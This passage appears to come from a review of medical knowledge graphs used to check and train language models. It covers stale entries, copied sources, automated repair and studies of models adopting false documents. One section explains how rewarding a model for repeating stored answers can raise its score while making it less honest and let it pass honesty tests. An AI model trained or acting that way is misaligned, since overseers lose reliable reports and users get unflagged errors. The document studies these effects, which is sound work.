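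Kansal and Jha call the graph a "verifiable ground truth" and drew both their training and test questions from it. Their small model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest test questions, but a stale link could put the same wrong answer into both answer keys, and the model would score higher for having learned it. However, Dedhia and colleagues also saw gains on outside medical exams, which suggests that most of what their model learned from the graph was sound.

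*Lung-R1* (2026) describes a model trained on a checker's verdicts. A program extracts the medical claims from the model's reasoning and counts how many are supported by a knowledge graph of lung disease. This count makes up a quarter of the reward, and the reasoning's consistency with the graph's links makes up another quarter. A correct claim that is newer than the graph lowers the reward. Once a model has learned a stale entry this way, the developer can't delete it as they could from the graph, and has to retrain the model.

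### How fast entries go stale

In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) followed 100 good systematic reviews and looked for signals that a review needed updating. A signal could be a gain or loss of statistical significance, a change of at least 50% in the size of an effect, or new information about harm that would matter to a doctor. A signal appeared within 5.5 years for half of the reviews, within two years for 23%, and by the day of publication for 7%.

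A simple model turns this into an estimate for a knowledge base. Suppose experts overturn or revise entries at a constant rate λ, and a curator reviews every entry every T years and fixes all the stale ones. At a time t after a review, a share e^(−λt) of the entries is still current and 1 − e^(−λt) is stale. Averaging over the whole interval from 0 to T gives:

average stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

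If entries have a median life of 5.5 years and go out of date at a constant rate λ, then λ is ln 2 ÷ 5.5, or 0.126 a year. If the curator reviews entries yearly, the share still current after a year is e^(−0.126), or 0.882, which leaves 0.118 stale. The average stale share between reviews is 1 − 0.118 ÷ 0.126, or about 6%.

| Time between reviews | Average stale share | Stale share just before the next review |
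|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3% | 6% |
| 1 year | 6% | 12% |
| 2 years | 12% | 22% |
| 5 years | 26% | 47% |
| 10 years | 43% | 72% |

The last column also gives the stale share of an unreviewed copy of that age. The assumption of a constant rate fits tolerably well, predicting 12% after one year and 22% after two, where Shojania and colleagues observed 15% and 23%. But a single rate for all of medicine is a poor guide to any one field. Reviews on cardiovascular topics went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others, while the names of the bones hardly change. Entries can also remain unreviewed when a new edition is published. For example, an old relationship that the UMLS copied from another vocabulary can pass through many editions unexamined.

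Radwan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeKG-CL*, measured how a real copy aged by rebuilding PrimeKG from the July 2023 versions of nine of its source databases and comparing the result with the June 2021 original. About 889,000 of the 8.1 million original records (11%) had disappeared after 25 months. The formula predicts 23% for a copy of that age.

But the two numbers measure different things. A record can disappear because a database reorganised its categories, even if nobody found the record false. Radwan and colleagues also counted the links from several sources as unchanged because they could not re-query those sources, mostly for licensing reasons. These sources include DrugBank, DrugCentral and SIDER, which hold much of the information on drugs' actions, uses and side effects. The 11% is therefore very weak evidence about entries like the one on aspirin.

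The rebuilt graph also had 5.8 million new records, more than six for every record that had disappeared. An old copy therefore has far more missing records than wrong ones, and the missing records are the bigger problem for a checker that treats missing claims as false.

### Out of date, wrong and reversed

A review that needs updating is usually not wrong. If new trials show that a drug cuts the risk of a stroke by 15% instead of 30%, this counts as a signal that the review needs updating, but the entry (drug, may prevent, stroke) is still true. *The epidemiology of systematic review updates* (Bastian, Doust and colleagues, 2019) looked at reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in them, and found that only 2.8% of those updated in 2003 had major changes to their conclusions. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* found a changed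 conclusion in 8 of 204 later updates (4%), although 111 of the 204 had no new trials to add to the main analysis.

The median time to an update in Bastian and colleagues' sample was three years, so a change in 2.8% of updates works out to very roughly 1% a year. With that rate in the formula, yearly review would leave about 0.5% of entries wrong on average, instead of 6% in need of revision. An unreviewed copy would be about 5% wrong after five and a half years. These figures are probably too low for a graph, because many Cochrane reviews conclude that the evidence is insufficient. That conclusion is hard to overturn, whereas a graph's entries are claims that a drug works.

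Studies of medical reversals give much higher numbers. A reversal happens when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than doing less or than the practice it replaced. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials, or 13%. One concerned tight stockings for stroke patients, which national guidelines recommended to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those with stockings had a clot, compared with 10.5% of those without, and the stockings caused more side effects.

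The 13% is a share of trials, not of medical practices, though most news reports would turn it into "13% of medical practices don't work". Of those trials, 1,373 tested new treatments, which can't be reversed. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, 24% found reversals. But researchers tend to test the practices they have doubts about, so neither figure applies to medicine as a whole. The share also varies by field. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found reversals in 4% of the trials in leading cancer journals, and in 13% of those that tested established practices.

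Advice that has been overturned can later be reinstated. Herrera-Perez and colleagues' list of reversals includes mammograms for women in their forties, because a large British trial had found no significant reduction in breast cancer deaths. The US task force now recommends screening from 40. A curator who deleted the old advice in 2019 because of that list would have had to restore it five years later.

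### Recording a dispute

Curators can avoid some of this back and forth by keeping both positions and labelling them. Wikidata has the most developed system for this among large public graphs. Each statement has a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated. It can also have references to its sources and qualifiers, which add details such as a start date, an end date or the name of someone who disputes it. According to Wikidata, the community decides the main value in a dispute by consensus, and editors can add other views if they give a source and suitable qualifiers. Editors mark errors as deprecated, ideally with a reason, but give values that were once correct an end date instead.

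The task force's advice on aspirin and first heart attacks could look like this (a made-up record, with the real dates and grades):

| | Earlier statement | Current statement |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Take it if the benefit outweighs the bleeding risk | Do not start |
| Applies to | Men aged 45 to 79 | Adults aged 60 and over |
| Grade | A | D |
| Start date | 2009 | 2022 |
| End date | 2016 | None |
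| Rank | Normal | Preferred |

The grade combines the strength of the evidence with the balance of benefit and harm. An A means that the task force is highly confident of a substantial benefit, and a D means that it advises against the practice. A checker with access to this record could identify that the first statement has expired and that the second doesn't apply to a 50-year-old. For the CDC's page on autism, a curator could leave "vaccines do not cause autism" in place and add that the CDC has disputed it since November 2025. The checker could then show users the disagreement without implying that the evidence had changed.

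Most of this disappears when a developer exports the data as plain triples. Wikidata's simplest export contains only the subject, relation and object of the best-ranked statements. A reviewer of *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* points out that the ranks alone determine which statements are included. Deprecated statements are left out, and so are normal ones if a preferred one exists for the same property. In the example, "do not start" would appear without its age group, and a checker might flag a model for saying that a 50-year-old should discuss aspirin with a doctor, which is the task force's advice for that age. If the editor had forgotten to mark the new statement as preferred, the export would contain both statements, with no dates to show which had expired.

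A "disputed by" qualifier disappears in the same way. The loss matters little for the statement on vaccines and autism, but it would make an open question, such as the one about vitamin D, look like a settled fact. Wikidata also offers a full export with all the labels, so a designer can avoid the problem by writing a checker that reads them.

The labels help only if editors use them, and for a long time they rarely did. In an old discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikidata's developers track their work, one developer counted about 50,000 deprecated statements and 160 million normal ones. Only about 400 of the deprecated statements included a reason.

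### Sources that copy each other

Settling disagreements between knowledge bases by majority vote gives unreliable sources as much weight as reliable ones. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong and colleagues at Google proposed estimating a website's reliability from the facts it states instead of its popularity. Their method starts with a guess at each source's accuracy and uses it to calculate which facts are probably true. It then re-estimates each source's accuracy from those facts, and repeats the two steps until the estimates converge. It separately estimates how often the extraction software misread a page, so that these errors don't count against the site. Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and estimated the reliability of 119 million web pages.

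Methods of this kind work well when sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose five sources are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. Three wrongly list a certain drug as preventing strokes, and two correctly list it as not preventing them. If the odds start out even, each source in favour multiplies the odds that the drug works by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and each source against divides them by 4. The final odds are 4 to 1, or an 80% probability that the drug works.

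If the three sources all copied the claim from the same old database, they amount to one vote. One "yes" against two independent "no" votes gives odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% probability that the claim is true. The program therefore reaches the correct answer, but only if it takes the copying into account.

If the program doesn't account for copying, re-estimating the sources' accuracy makes things worse. Suppose five sources answer the same ten questions, and three of them are copies that share an error on two questions. The program treats the majority answer as correct, so it scores the copies 10 out of 10 and the two independent sources 8 out of 10. In fact, the copies got 8 right and the independent sources got all 10. In the next round, the copies' votes count for even more.

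Shared mistakes can reveal copying. Two good sources will agree on most true facts anyway, but they are unlikely to make the same unusual error independently. Dong and colleagues used this in 2009 to estimate which sources depend on which. Recording where each entry came from is simpler and more reliable, because a designer can then count origins instead of copies. These records are especially important for medical graphs, since many of them import the same vocabularies through the UMLS. News sites and health agencies that repeated the WHO's early position on the airborne spread of COVID-19 were also closer to one source than to many independent ones.

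A method that measures reliability by agreement puts early dissenters at a disadvantage, even if it has perfect information about which sources copied from others. In 1983, it would have given a lower reliability rating to any source that blamed ulcers on bacteria, and so given less weight to that source's claims on other questions.

### Automated repair

Wikidata has over a billion referenced claims, too many to review by hand, so researchers have tried to automate the work. For *AutoVU-KG*, Gader and Algergawy (2025) built a program that finds and replaces outdated facts. A language model picks out relations that are likely to change, such as a company's chief executive but not a person's birthplace. The program then searches the web and passes the results to a model, which outputs the current value and rates its own confidence as high, medium or low. The program updates the graph if the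 confidence is high and otherwise sends the case to a person for review.

In samples from Wikidata, 46% of 339 entries for chief executives and 62% of 325 entries for leaders of international organisations were out of date. The best model corrected 90% of the outdated entries for chief executives, but no model corrected more than 65% of those for leaders of international organisations, who get less press coverage.

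The confidence ratings were a weak point. On the leaders, GPT-4o-mini was right 73.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 70.1%, but GPT-4o-mini gave a high rating to 90.7% of its wrong answers, against 27.1% for Llama 3.1. Over 325 entries, about 78 wrong answers from GPT-4o-mini would skip human review, compared with about 26 from Llama 3.1. Gader and Algergawy suggest that GPT-4o-mini relied on only one or a few web pages, and so encountered fewer contradictions that might have lowered its confidence rating. Both models are old and fairly weak. The task was also easy in one respect, since an organisation has only one leader at a time and nobody disputes who it is, while questions about medical treatment rarely have a single undisputed answer.

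*ProVe* checks whether a Wikidata statement's reference supports it. It extracts the text of the referenced page, rewrites the triple as a sentence, picks the five most relevant passages and judges whether each one supports the sentence, refutes it or does neither. Its verdicts were right for 87.5% of references that state things in ordinary prose and for 79.4% overall. ProVe is useful for finding bad citations, but it can't find stale entries. If the entry on aspirin cited the 1989 trial, ProVe should mark the entry as supported, because the trial supports it.

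Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models can judge a graph's facts more generally. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) tested several models on 13,530 facts from three general-knowledge graphs and concluded that the models were not yet stable or reliable enough for real use. Web evidence helped only in some cases, and a majority vote among models did not consistently beat the best single model. Shami and colleagues warn that models trained on overlapping data may share misconceptions, which a vote then amplifies, much like the copying problem among databases. Many of the models were small. The strongest current models would probably do better, but they also learn from much of the same text.

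Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, asked models to estimate what share of a graph's facts is correct. The estimates were off by up to 45%. They therefore used the models' votes only to sort the facts into groups that look mostly right, mostly wrong or doubtful, and people then checked a random sample from each group. If the models sort badly, people have to check more facts, but the estimate stays unbiased because it uses only the human labels. On real graphs, this method reduced the effort of human checking by 11% to 54%.

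### When models repair the base that checks them

Automated repair can also make a checker useless without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer uses a model to fill gaps in a graph, and the model generates 100 statements about a group of drugs, five of them false. All 100 are added to the graph as triples. When the developer later tests the model on the same statements, every one matches an entry, so the measured error rate is zero even though five are still false. Another model trained on similar text may share some of these errors, and the graph will seem to confirm those as well.

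Some checkers already use graphs that models helped to write. In *No Need to Be a Know-It-All*, Qudus, Pokharel and colleagues (2026) fill in missing links with triples that software, including a language model, extracts from text such as Wikipedia articles. They acknowledge that nobody has fully verified these triples. The additions made several path-based checkers better at separating true claims from false ones, in some cases much better, so most of the new triples were probably right. They also instructed the model to use only what the text said, which is safer than letting it write from memory. But if Wikipedia has an error, or the model misreads a sentence, a checker using the enlarged graph will count the resulting wrong triple as evidence.

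Training models on rewards from a graph can create a feedback loop. One model adds a false triple to the graph, the next model is rewarded for repeating it, and that model then helps repair the graph. Each round adds apparent agreement but no evidence. A curator can limit this by labelling model-written entries and excluding them from the data used to test or train models. People also need to check a random sample of entries against the original research, as in Marchesin and colleagues' method, because other graphs and models may contain copies of the same mistake.

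## What a model does when the knowledge base contradicts it

A language model and a knowledge base both reflect the medical literature as it stood at some earlier time, so when they disagree, either may be out of date.

### How old the model's answers are

To measure this, *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) introduces MedChangeQA, a test made up of questions on which the medical consensus had changed. A language model turned Cochrane reviews published up to January 2024 into questions, each with a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed on 512 of these. For example, the verdict on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children changed from "not enough information" in 2011 to "supported" in 2019. Two people checked all 512 verdicts by hand.

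Eight models answering from memory gave the outdated verdict between 32.0% (OLMo 2) and 40.6% (DeepSeek V3) of the time. Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight rely on outdated knowledge, but picking one of the three verdicts at random would also give the outdated one a third of the time. Always answering "not enough information" would give it 46% of the time, because that was the old verdict on 237 of the questions. Against the latest verdicts, the models' average F1 scores ranged from 26 to 35, and random guessing would score about 33. The models seem to have learned little about either the old or the latest verdicts.

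Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, designed a test that separates outdated knowledge from guessing more clearly. They compared successive versions of clinical guidelines to write the 721 multiple-choice questions in TempoMed-Bench. Each question offers the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% and the two wrong answers 2.9% combined. If its mistakes had been random guesses, it would have chosen the wrong answers about twice as often as the outdated one. It chose them about a fifth as often, so it had learned some of the outdated advice. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

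Guan and colleagues found that models' accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. They suggest this is because new guidelines appear in much less of the training text than ones people have cited for years. Vladika and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo 2's public training data, where the titles of older Cochrane reviews appear more often than those of recent ones. A model can therefore give the old answer even if its training text included the new one.

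Models are also bad at identifying when an answer was valid. Guan and colleagues asked models, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether a statement agreed with the latest guideline at the time. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new in the right year for only 3.6% of the guideline changes, and for 78.2% its answers followed no coherent pattern. These percentages imply a sample of just 55 changes. A model that performs this way can't reliably warn users that its answer is out of date.

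### Showing the model the newer entry

Giving the model the current text along with the question can help, but not reliably. Vladika and colleagues tried a crude version of this, adding the abstract of the first PubMed result. The F1 scores of the five models they tested this way rose by 3 to 16 points, but none got above 42. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two sets of search tools. One raised its accuracy on current guidelines from 79.7% to 85.3%, and the other lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure they examined, the search returned the right guideline along with other web pages, and the model still answered wrongly.

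Neither experiment can distinguish failures to find the right evidence from failures to use it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) removed the search. Its test, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 revisions to guideline recommendations, such as a changed dose or a wider group of eligible patients. For each revision, the model received the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. GPT-5 then judged whether the answer recognised the revision, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it used the revision in full.

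All 14 models recognised far more revisions than they fully used. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% and fully used 77.9%, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. Among open-weight models, the gap was 26 to 37 points. Some gap was inevitable, because an answer can hardly use a whole revision without recognising it, so the clinical verdicts are more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct 91.6% of the time, so about one in twelve was wrong even though the model had been given the right text.

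Two clinicians checked 300 answers and were slightly stricter than GPT-5. They found that 144 answers had not fully used the revision and 61 of these were clinically wrong. The other 83 left something out but still gave sound advice.

Few of the failures came from repeating the old recommendation. Qwen3-4B, the small model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. More often it left out a qualification, gave the recommendation the wrong strength or applied it to the wrong patients. Telling it to prioritize the new text reduced outdated content to 4.3% and made slightly more answers clinically correct, but did not measurably increase how often it made full use of that text.

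Graph-based checkers can miss errors in doses, exceptions and patient groups, because a plain triple leaves out these details. A model trained on a new guideline may name the right drug for the wrong patients, and a checker that looks up only the drug and the disease would mark the answer correct.

### When models defer and when they resist

In ChronoEvo the newer text is always right. A knowledge base can also be wrong while the model is right, and a good model would tell the two cases apart. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this in *ClashEval* with 1,294 questions, 249 of them about drug doses. They asked each question first without a document, then with one in which they had changed the answer by an amount ranging from slight to absurd.

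GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with the document's wrong one 60.8% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus 31.3%. When the document was right and the model wrong, both adopted the document's answer in about 90% of cases. The models adopted the document's answer more often when they had been less confident in their first answer, and less often when the document's figure was further from it. For example, GPT-4o put the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation at 20 mg, where the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg but not versions that gave 3 mg and 300 mg. This pattern protects users more against typing errors than against outdated entries, because an outdated dose is usually plausible.

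These models are now old. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested newer ones on 450 trivia questions, mostly about films and books. He placed a false sentence before the question, such as one naming the wrong director, and varied the circumstances. The figures show how often the model gave the false answer.

| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
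| The false sentence comes before the question | 99% | 98% |
| The model has already answered, then sees the sentence | 85% | 84% |
| The same, for the best-known facts only | 72% | 71% |
| The prompt says to use only the document | 100% | 100% |
| The prompt says to use its own knowledge | 8% | 6% |

The instruction mattered much more than how well known the fact was, but not every model followed it equally well. DeepSeek V3 still gave the false answer 71% of the time when told to rely on its own knowledge. A developer who builds a chatbot on a knowledge base can therefore change its answers substantially with a few words in the prompt.

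The results don't show that models have become more likely to accept false documents since 2024. *ClashEval* included absurd documents and counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 could answer only about half of the trivia questions correctly on its own. The scoring also searched each reply for a name, so it cannot show how often a model gave the document's answer but expressed doubt.

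Trivia is a poor substitute for medicine in one respect, because medical recommendations change and facts such as who directed a film don't. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper that draws on experiments from 2024, reports that models are least likely to be swayed by documents about facts that change over time or that people dispute. If that held for current models in medicine, they would resist correction where they most need it. The ChronoEvo results make this less worrying, since even the weakest of the 14 models recognised 87% of the revisions. But those models were given the old and new recommendations side by side, which makes it obvious that something has changed in a way that a single entry contradicting the model's memory does not.

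### When the sources disagree with each other

A model that searches several knowledge bases or websites will often find support for both sides of a dispute. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested a simple case of this by giving models a controversial yes-or-no question with one paragraph supporting each answer, then recording which paragraph the model's answer agreed with. It also asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was. These ratings had little correlation with which paragraphs the answers agreed with, so a model's rating of a source is a poor predictor of whether it will side with that source.

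When a model is given two documents that contradict each other, their order can change its answer. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) contains 920 health questions, each with a known answer and two contradictory documents. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) gave six open-weight models both documents and then swapped their order, which changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers. The way a search engine ranks pages could therefore change the medical advice a user gets.

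The number of documents supporting an answer also affects whether a model reports it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), Wang, Prasad and colleagues describe RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions paired with documents that mix legitimate disagreement with error. For the question of when Michael Jordan was born, some documents correctly give 1963 for the basketball player, and one correctly gives 1956 for a professor of the same name. Others give 1998, which is wrong for both men. A model gets credit only if it reports every valid answer and no false ones. With ordinary prompting, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, did this on 32.6% of questions. When three documents supported one valid answer and only one document supported another, the models tended to omit the second answer.

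For medical knowledge bases, this is the copying problem again, because three databases that imported the same outdated entry will look like three supporting documents. Wang and colleagues tried giving each document to a separate copy of the model and having the copies debate, so that a claim found in only one document would still be considered. This method raised Llama's score only to 34.4%.

How a model should respond depends on why its sources disagree. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues had experts sort 458 questions and their search results by the kind of conflict, and defined the right response to each kind. If some pages are out of date, the model should use the newest. If a page is wrong, the model should ignore it. If the answers are compatible, it should combine them. If experts or studies really disagree, it should describe the debate neutrally.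 When all the pages agree, it should just answer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right kind of response to only 36.2% of questions with conflicting opinions or research, compared with 74% to 83% of the other questions. On the disputed questions, it usually presented one view, or several with a strong tilt towards one. Its success rate on them rose to 87.9% when the prompt named the kind of conflict, but in ordinary use nobody supplies that label. When the model had to work out the kind of conflict before answering, it responded properly to 73.3% of the disputed questions, but it also hedged needlessly a little more often when the sources agreed.

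A more recent study, *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), found less benefit from instructions. It had three models write short reports from web pages that contradicted each other, then checked each claim in the reports against every page separately. A claim counted as contested if at least one page supported it and at least one contradicted it. A checker that pools its sources would pass such a claim. About half of the claims were contested. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the share was 51% with a plain prompt and 50% with detailed rules about hedging and naming sources. For Qwen3, the detailed rules raised the share slightly.

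However, the score penalises some good answers. If a report states that one study found a benefit and another found none, the method may split this into two claims, each of which some page contradicts. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why the detailed rules seemed to have so little effect. They got better evidence from a different experiment, in which they told models which of their claims were contested and let them answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 74% of the wrong answers on which the method had found a conflict, and made about 3% of the right ones wrong. In one failure in these tests, the model had correctly answered that only importing and selling chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, but changed its answer because several official-looking pages were wrong.

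Models can report that sources disagree, but by default they often don't. A user who gets a single confident answer therefore can't tell whether the sources agreed.

### A higher score and a less honest model

A developer can remove every conflict the checker would flag by training or instructing the model to give the knowledge base's answer. But a model is honest when what it says matches what it internally represents as true, so this change may make it less honest.

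In an invented example, a model and a knowledge base agree on 90 of 100 statements, all 90 of which are true. They disagree on the other ten, where the knowledge base is right on six and the model on four.

| What the model does | Matches the knowledge base | True | Matches the model's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its own view | 90 | 94 | 100 |
| Repeats the entry as its own view | 100 | 96 | 90 |

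The score against the knowledge base rises by ten points, accuracy rises by two, and honesty falls by ten. If the model had been right on six of the disputed statements and the entry on four, the score would still have risen by ten, but accuracy would have fallen by two. A developer who looks only at the score would see the same improvement in both cases.

A model isn't being dishonest if it changes its answer because the entry persuaded it, just as a doctor isn't lying when she changes her advice after reading a new guideline. But a tester can't tell from the changed answer alone whether the model was persuaded or just obeyed. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that much of what looks like persuasion is obedience, because models that had followed the false sentence almost every time mostly stopped when told to use their own knowledge. The results don't settle this, since the same instruction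 also warned that the document might contain errors, which is a reason to trust it less. To check whether a model was persuaded, a tester could let it read the entry and then ask the question neutrally in several ways, much as MASK does.

Whether an answer is dishonest also depends on how the model phrases it. If a model is told to answer only from a document, and the user knows this, the model is reporting what the document contains. A hospital's chatbot can honestly tell a nurse that the hospital's protocol sets a dose of 5 mg, even if the model represents 10 mg as the right dose, though it should probably mention its doubt. If it tells her that 5 mg is the right dose, it asserts something it represents as false.

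Training can make this harder to detect. If a developer rewards the model for giving the stored answer for long enough, the model may start giving it under neutral questioning too. It would then pass the usual test of honesty again while repeating any errors in the entry.

### Three answers to one contested question

Doctors have argued for years, for example, about graded exercise therapy for ME/CFS, also known as chronic fatigue syndrome. Patients in the therapy increase their activity on a fixed schedule, but many people with the illness get worse after exertion. NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England, advises against the therapy. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments, found some evidence of benefit. Suppose someone with the illness asks a chatbot whether the therapy would help, and the knowledge base contains only the NICE position.

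The model could repeat the entry and answer that graded exercise should not be used. The best argument for this is accountability. Anyone can look up who wrote the entry and why, everybody who asks gets the same answer, and a curator who finds a mistake can fix it in one place. Repeating the entry also avoids relying on the model's judgement, which can change when two documents are given in a different order. If the entries are right more often than the model, as they were in the table above, repeating them will give more users a correct answer.

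But the patient never learns that there is a dispute, and a German patient might be puzzled when her doctor recommends the therapy. The answer is also only as reliable as the curator. A chatbot that repeated the CDC's advice on vaccines would have changed its answers in 2025 and 2026 when the agency's leadership changed. And if the model internally represents the entry as false, repeating it without attribution is dishonest.

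The model could instead state its own view, perhaps that the therapy may help some people with milder illness and harm others. This is honest, and it would be the best of the three answers if the model had weighed the evidence well. A model may have been trained on reports of trials that no curator has yet added, and its answer doesn't depend on which body a health secretary controls. The answer also gives the patient something she can act on.

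A model's answer may reflect how often a claim appeared in its training text more than how good the evidence was. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) warns that models trained mostly on American medical text may default to American conventions. Sometimes there is also no single right answer. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) compares guidelines on osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile. American doctors estimate the risk of a fracture from bone density and a tool with about ten variables, while the guideline for German-speaking countries uses a tool with about fifty more variables. Both draw on the same international research, and they differ partly because of local circumstances and preferences. A popular model that gives an odd answer would also give it to millions of people, far more than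 one doctor with an odd opinion could mislead.

Finally, the model could attribute each position and state its own confidence. It would tell the patient that NICE advises against the therapy, that IQWiG found some benefit, and that the two bodies weighed the trials differently. It could add that it is unsure which is right, and that a schedule ignoring worsening symptoms looks risky. Every part of this answer can be true and honest whichever body turns out to be right.

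In outline, the medical question-answering system described in *ARCagent* (2026) keeps a register of known conflicts between guidelines. A user who asks in plain words whether they can exercise with ME/CFS gets both the English and the German positions. The guidelines agree on how to pace activities, so the system gives that advice without declaring a conflict. The weakness of a register is that somebody has to know about a dispute and list it before the system can report it.

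The main objection to attribution is false balance. A model that gave the CDC's page on autism and the research on autism equal space would mislead parents badly, even if it quoted both correctly. Stating the model's confidence keeps the answer from treating every official disagreement as an open question. This reintroduces the model's own judgement, with its problems, but the user can at least see the positions being judged. Attributed answers are also longer, and some patients will want a recommendation rather than a survey.

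For ME/CFS, the attributed answer seems clearly the best of the three, because competent bodies have examined the same evidence and disagree. It is the worst choice for a settled question, which the model should answer directly. The hard part is that the model has to classify the question as disputed or settled. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the kind of conflict correctly in 65% of the cases that Cattan and colleagues gave it, the highest score of the models they tested.

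Checkers would also have to change. If an extractor reduces the attributed answer to (graded exercise, helps, ME/CFS) and drops IQWiG's name, a checker that uses the NICE entry will flag it. The most careful answer would then score worse than one that only repeats the entry.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should behave, and both cover this problem. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says Claude should match its confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of "official scientific or government bodies". Claude should offer balanced information on genuinely contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. But the constitution also warns against "false balance" and says Claude should be plain where the evidence is clear. Its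 honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so explaining a doctrine to someone who knows it is a doctrine doesn't count as endorsing it. By the same reasoning, Claude could report what a knowledge base says without claiming that it is true.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that a model should describe the significant views on a question, especially those that reliable sources support, and "allocate attention proportionally" to the support for each. The Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. It also counts deliberately withholding important information as a form of lying.

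Both companies would reject simply repeating an entry that the model represents as false, and both come close to recommending an answer that attributes the claim to its source when the dispute is real. They differ most on official bodies. Anthropic explicitly tells its model that it may disagree with them. OpenAI's rule depends on which sources are reliable, so the model has to judge whether a health agency still is. Anthropic's approach is safer if a government captures an agency, but riskier if the model overrates its own reading of the evidence.

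These documents set out what the companies want models to do, but models don't always do it. In *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (2026), Ross describes a small example in which a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT the sort of questions a hesitant parent might ask. ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination, cited the CDC's advice to give two doses, and answered that the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism.

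ChatGPT followed the CDC on the vaccine schedule but contradicted the agency's rewritten page on autism. A model that follows the evidence rather than the institution should answer this way, although a developer's specific instructions about vaccines could produce the same answers. Ross doesn't mention the change to the CDC's page when describing the autism answer. An explanation of why ChatGPT's answer differed from the page might have been more helpful to a parent who had seen the page.

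The researchers also tested the opposite case, asking ChatGPT what to tell a doctor in support of refusing the vaccine. ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through the evidence on each concern. It also found a paediatric practice that accepts unvaccinated children, and pointed out that accepting them is different from signing exemptions. ChatGPT gave reasonable answers without lecturing the parent or helping her mislead anyone.

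ChatGPT did less well when asked for the key papers on the vaccine's health risks. It said it would separate papers on real side effects from those that had been contradicted or retracted, but then listed none. Such papers exist, and in another answer ChatGPT mentioned that the vaccine can occasionally cause seizures with fever. A parent who wanted to read the evidence might well have concluded that the chatbot was hiding something. The test was informal, with no count of repeated attempts and no record of which model answered, so the omission may have been a one-off.

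## How platforms moderated medical claims during the pandemic

Social media companies were checking people's statements against official medical advice years before developers tried the same with chatbots. From early 2020, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed, hid or labelled posts that contradicted health authorities about COVID-19. Much of the targeted content was plainly false. But the authorities changed their minds on several important questions, and the platforms acted against some people who turned out to be right or at least had a reasonable argument.

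### How official advice became a list of banned claims

Before 2020 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, seldom removed health misinformation, though it did so during a measles outbreak in Samoa. In January 2020 the company began to remove whole categories of claims worldwide. Meta (2022) sets out three conditions for a ban. There had to be a public health emergency, and a health authority such as the WHO or the CDC had to judge both that the claim was false and that it could directly contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm. By mid-2022 Meta's public list of banned claims had 80 entries, covering masks, vaccines, cures, transmission and hospitals.

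Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. The board's *Policy advisory opinion 2022-01, Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023) describes how a claim got onto the list of claims Meta removed. Meta's staff looked for claims that were spreading and asked a health authority about them. In one exchange, they asked whether the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks was false and whether it could lead people to refuse the vaccine. The authority answered that there was no evidence for the claim and that unfounded fear of heart attacks could discourage vaccination. It also mentioned cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination, especially in teenage boys and young men. A moderator who had only the entry "vaccines cause heart attacks: false" might well remove an accurate warning about myocarditis.

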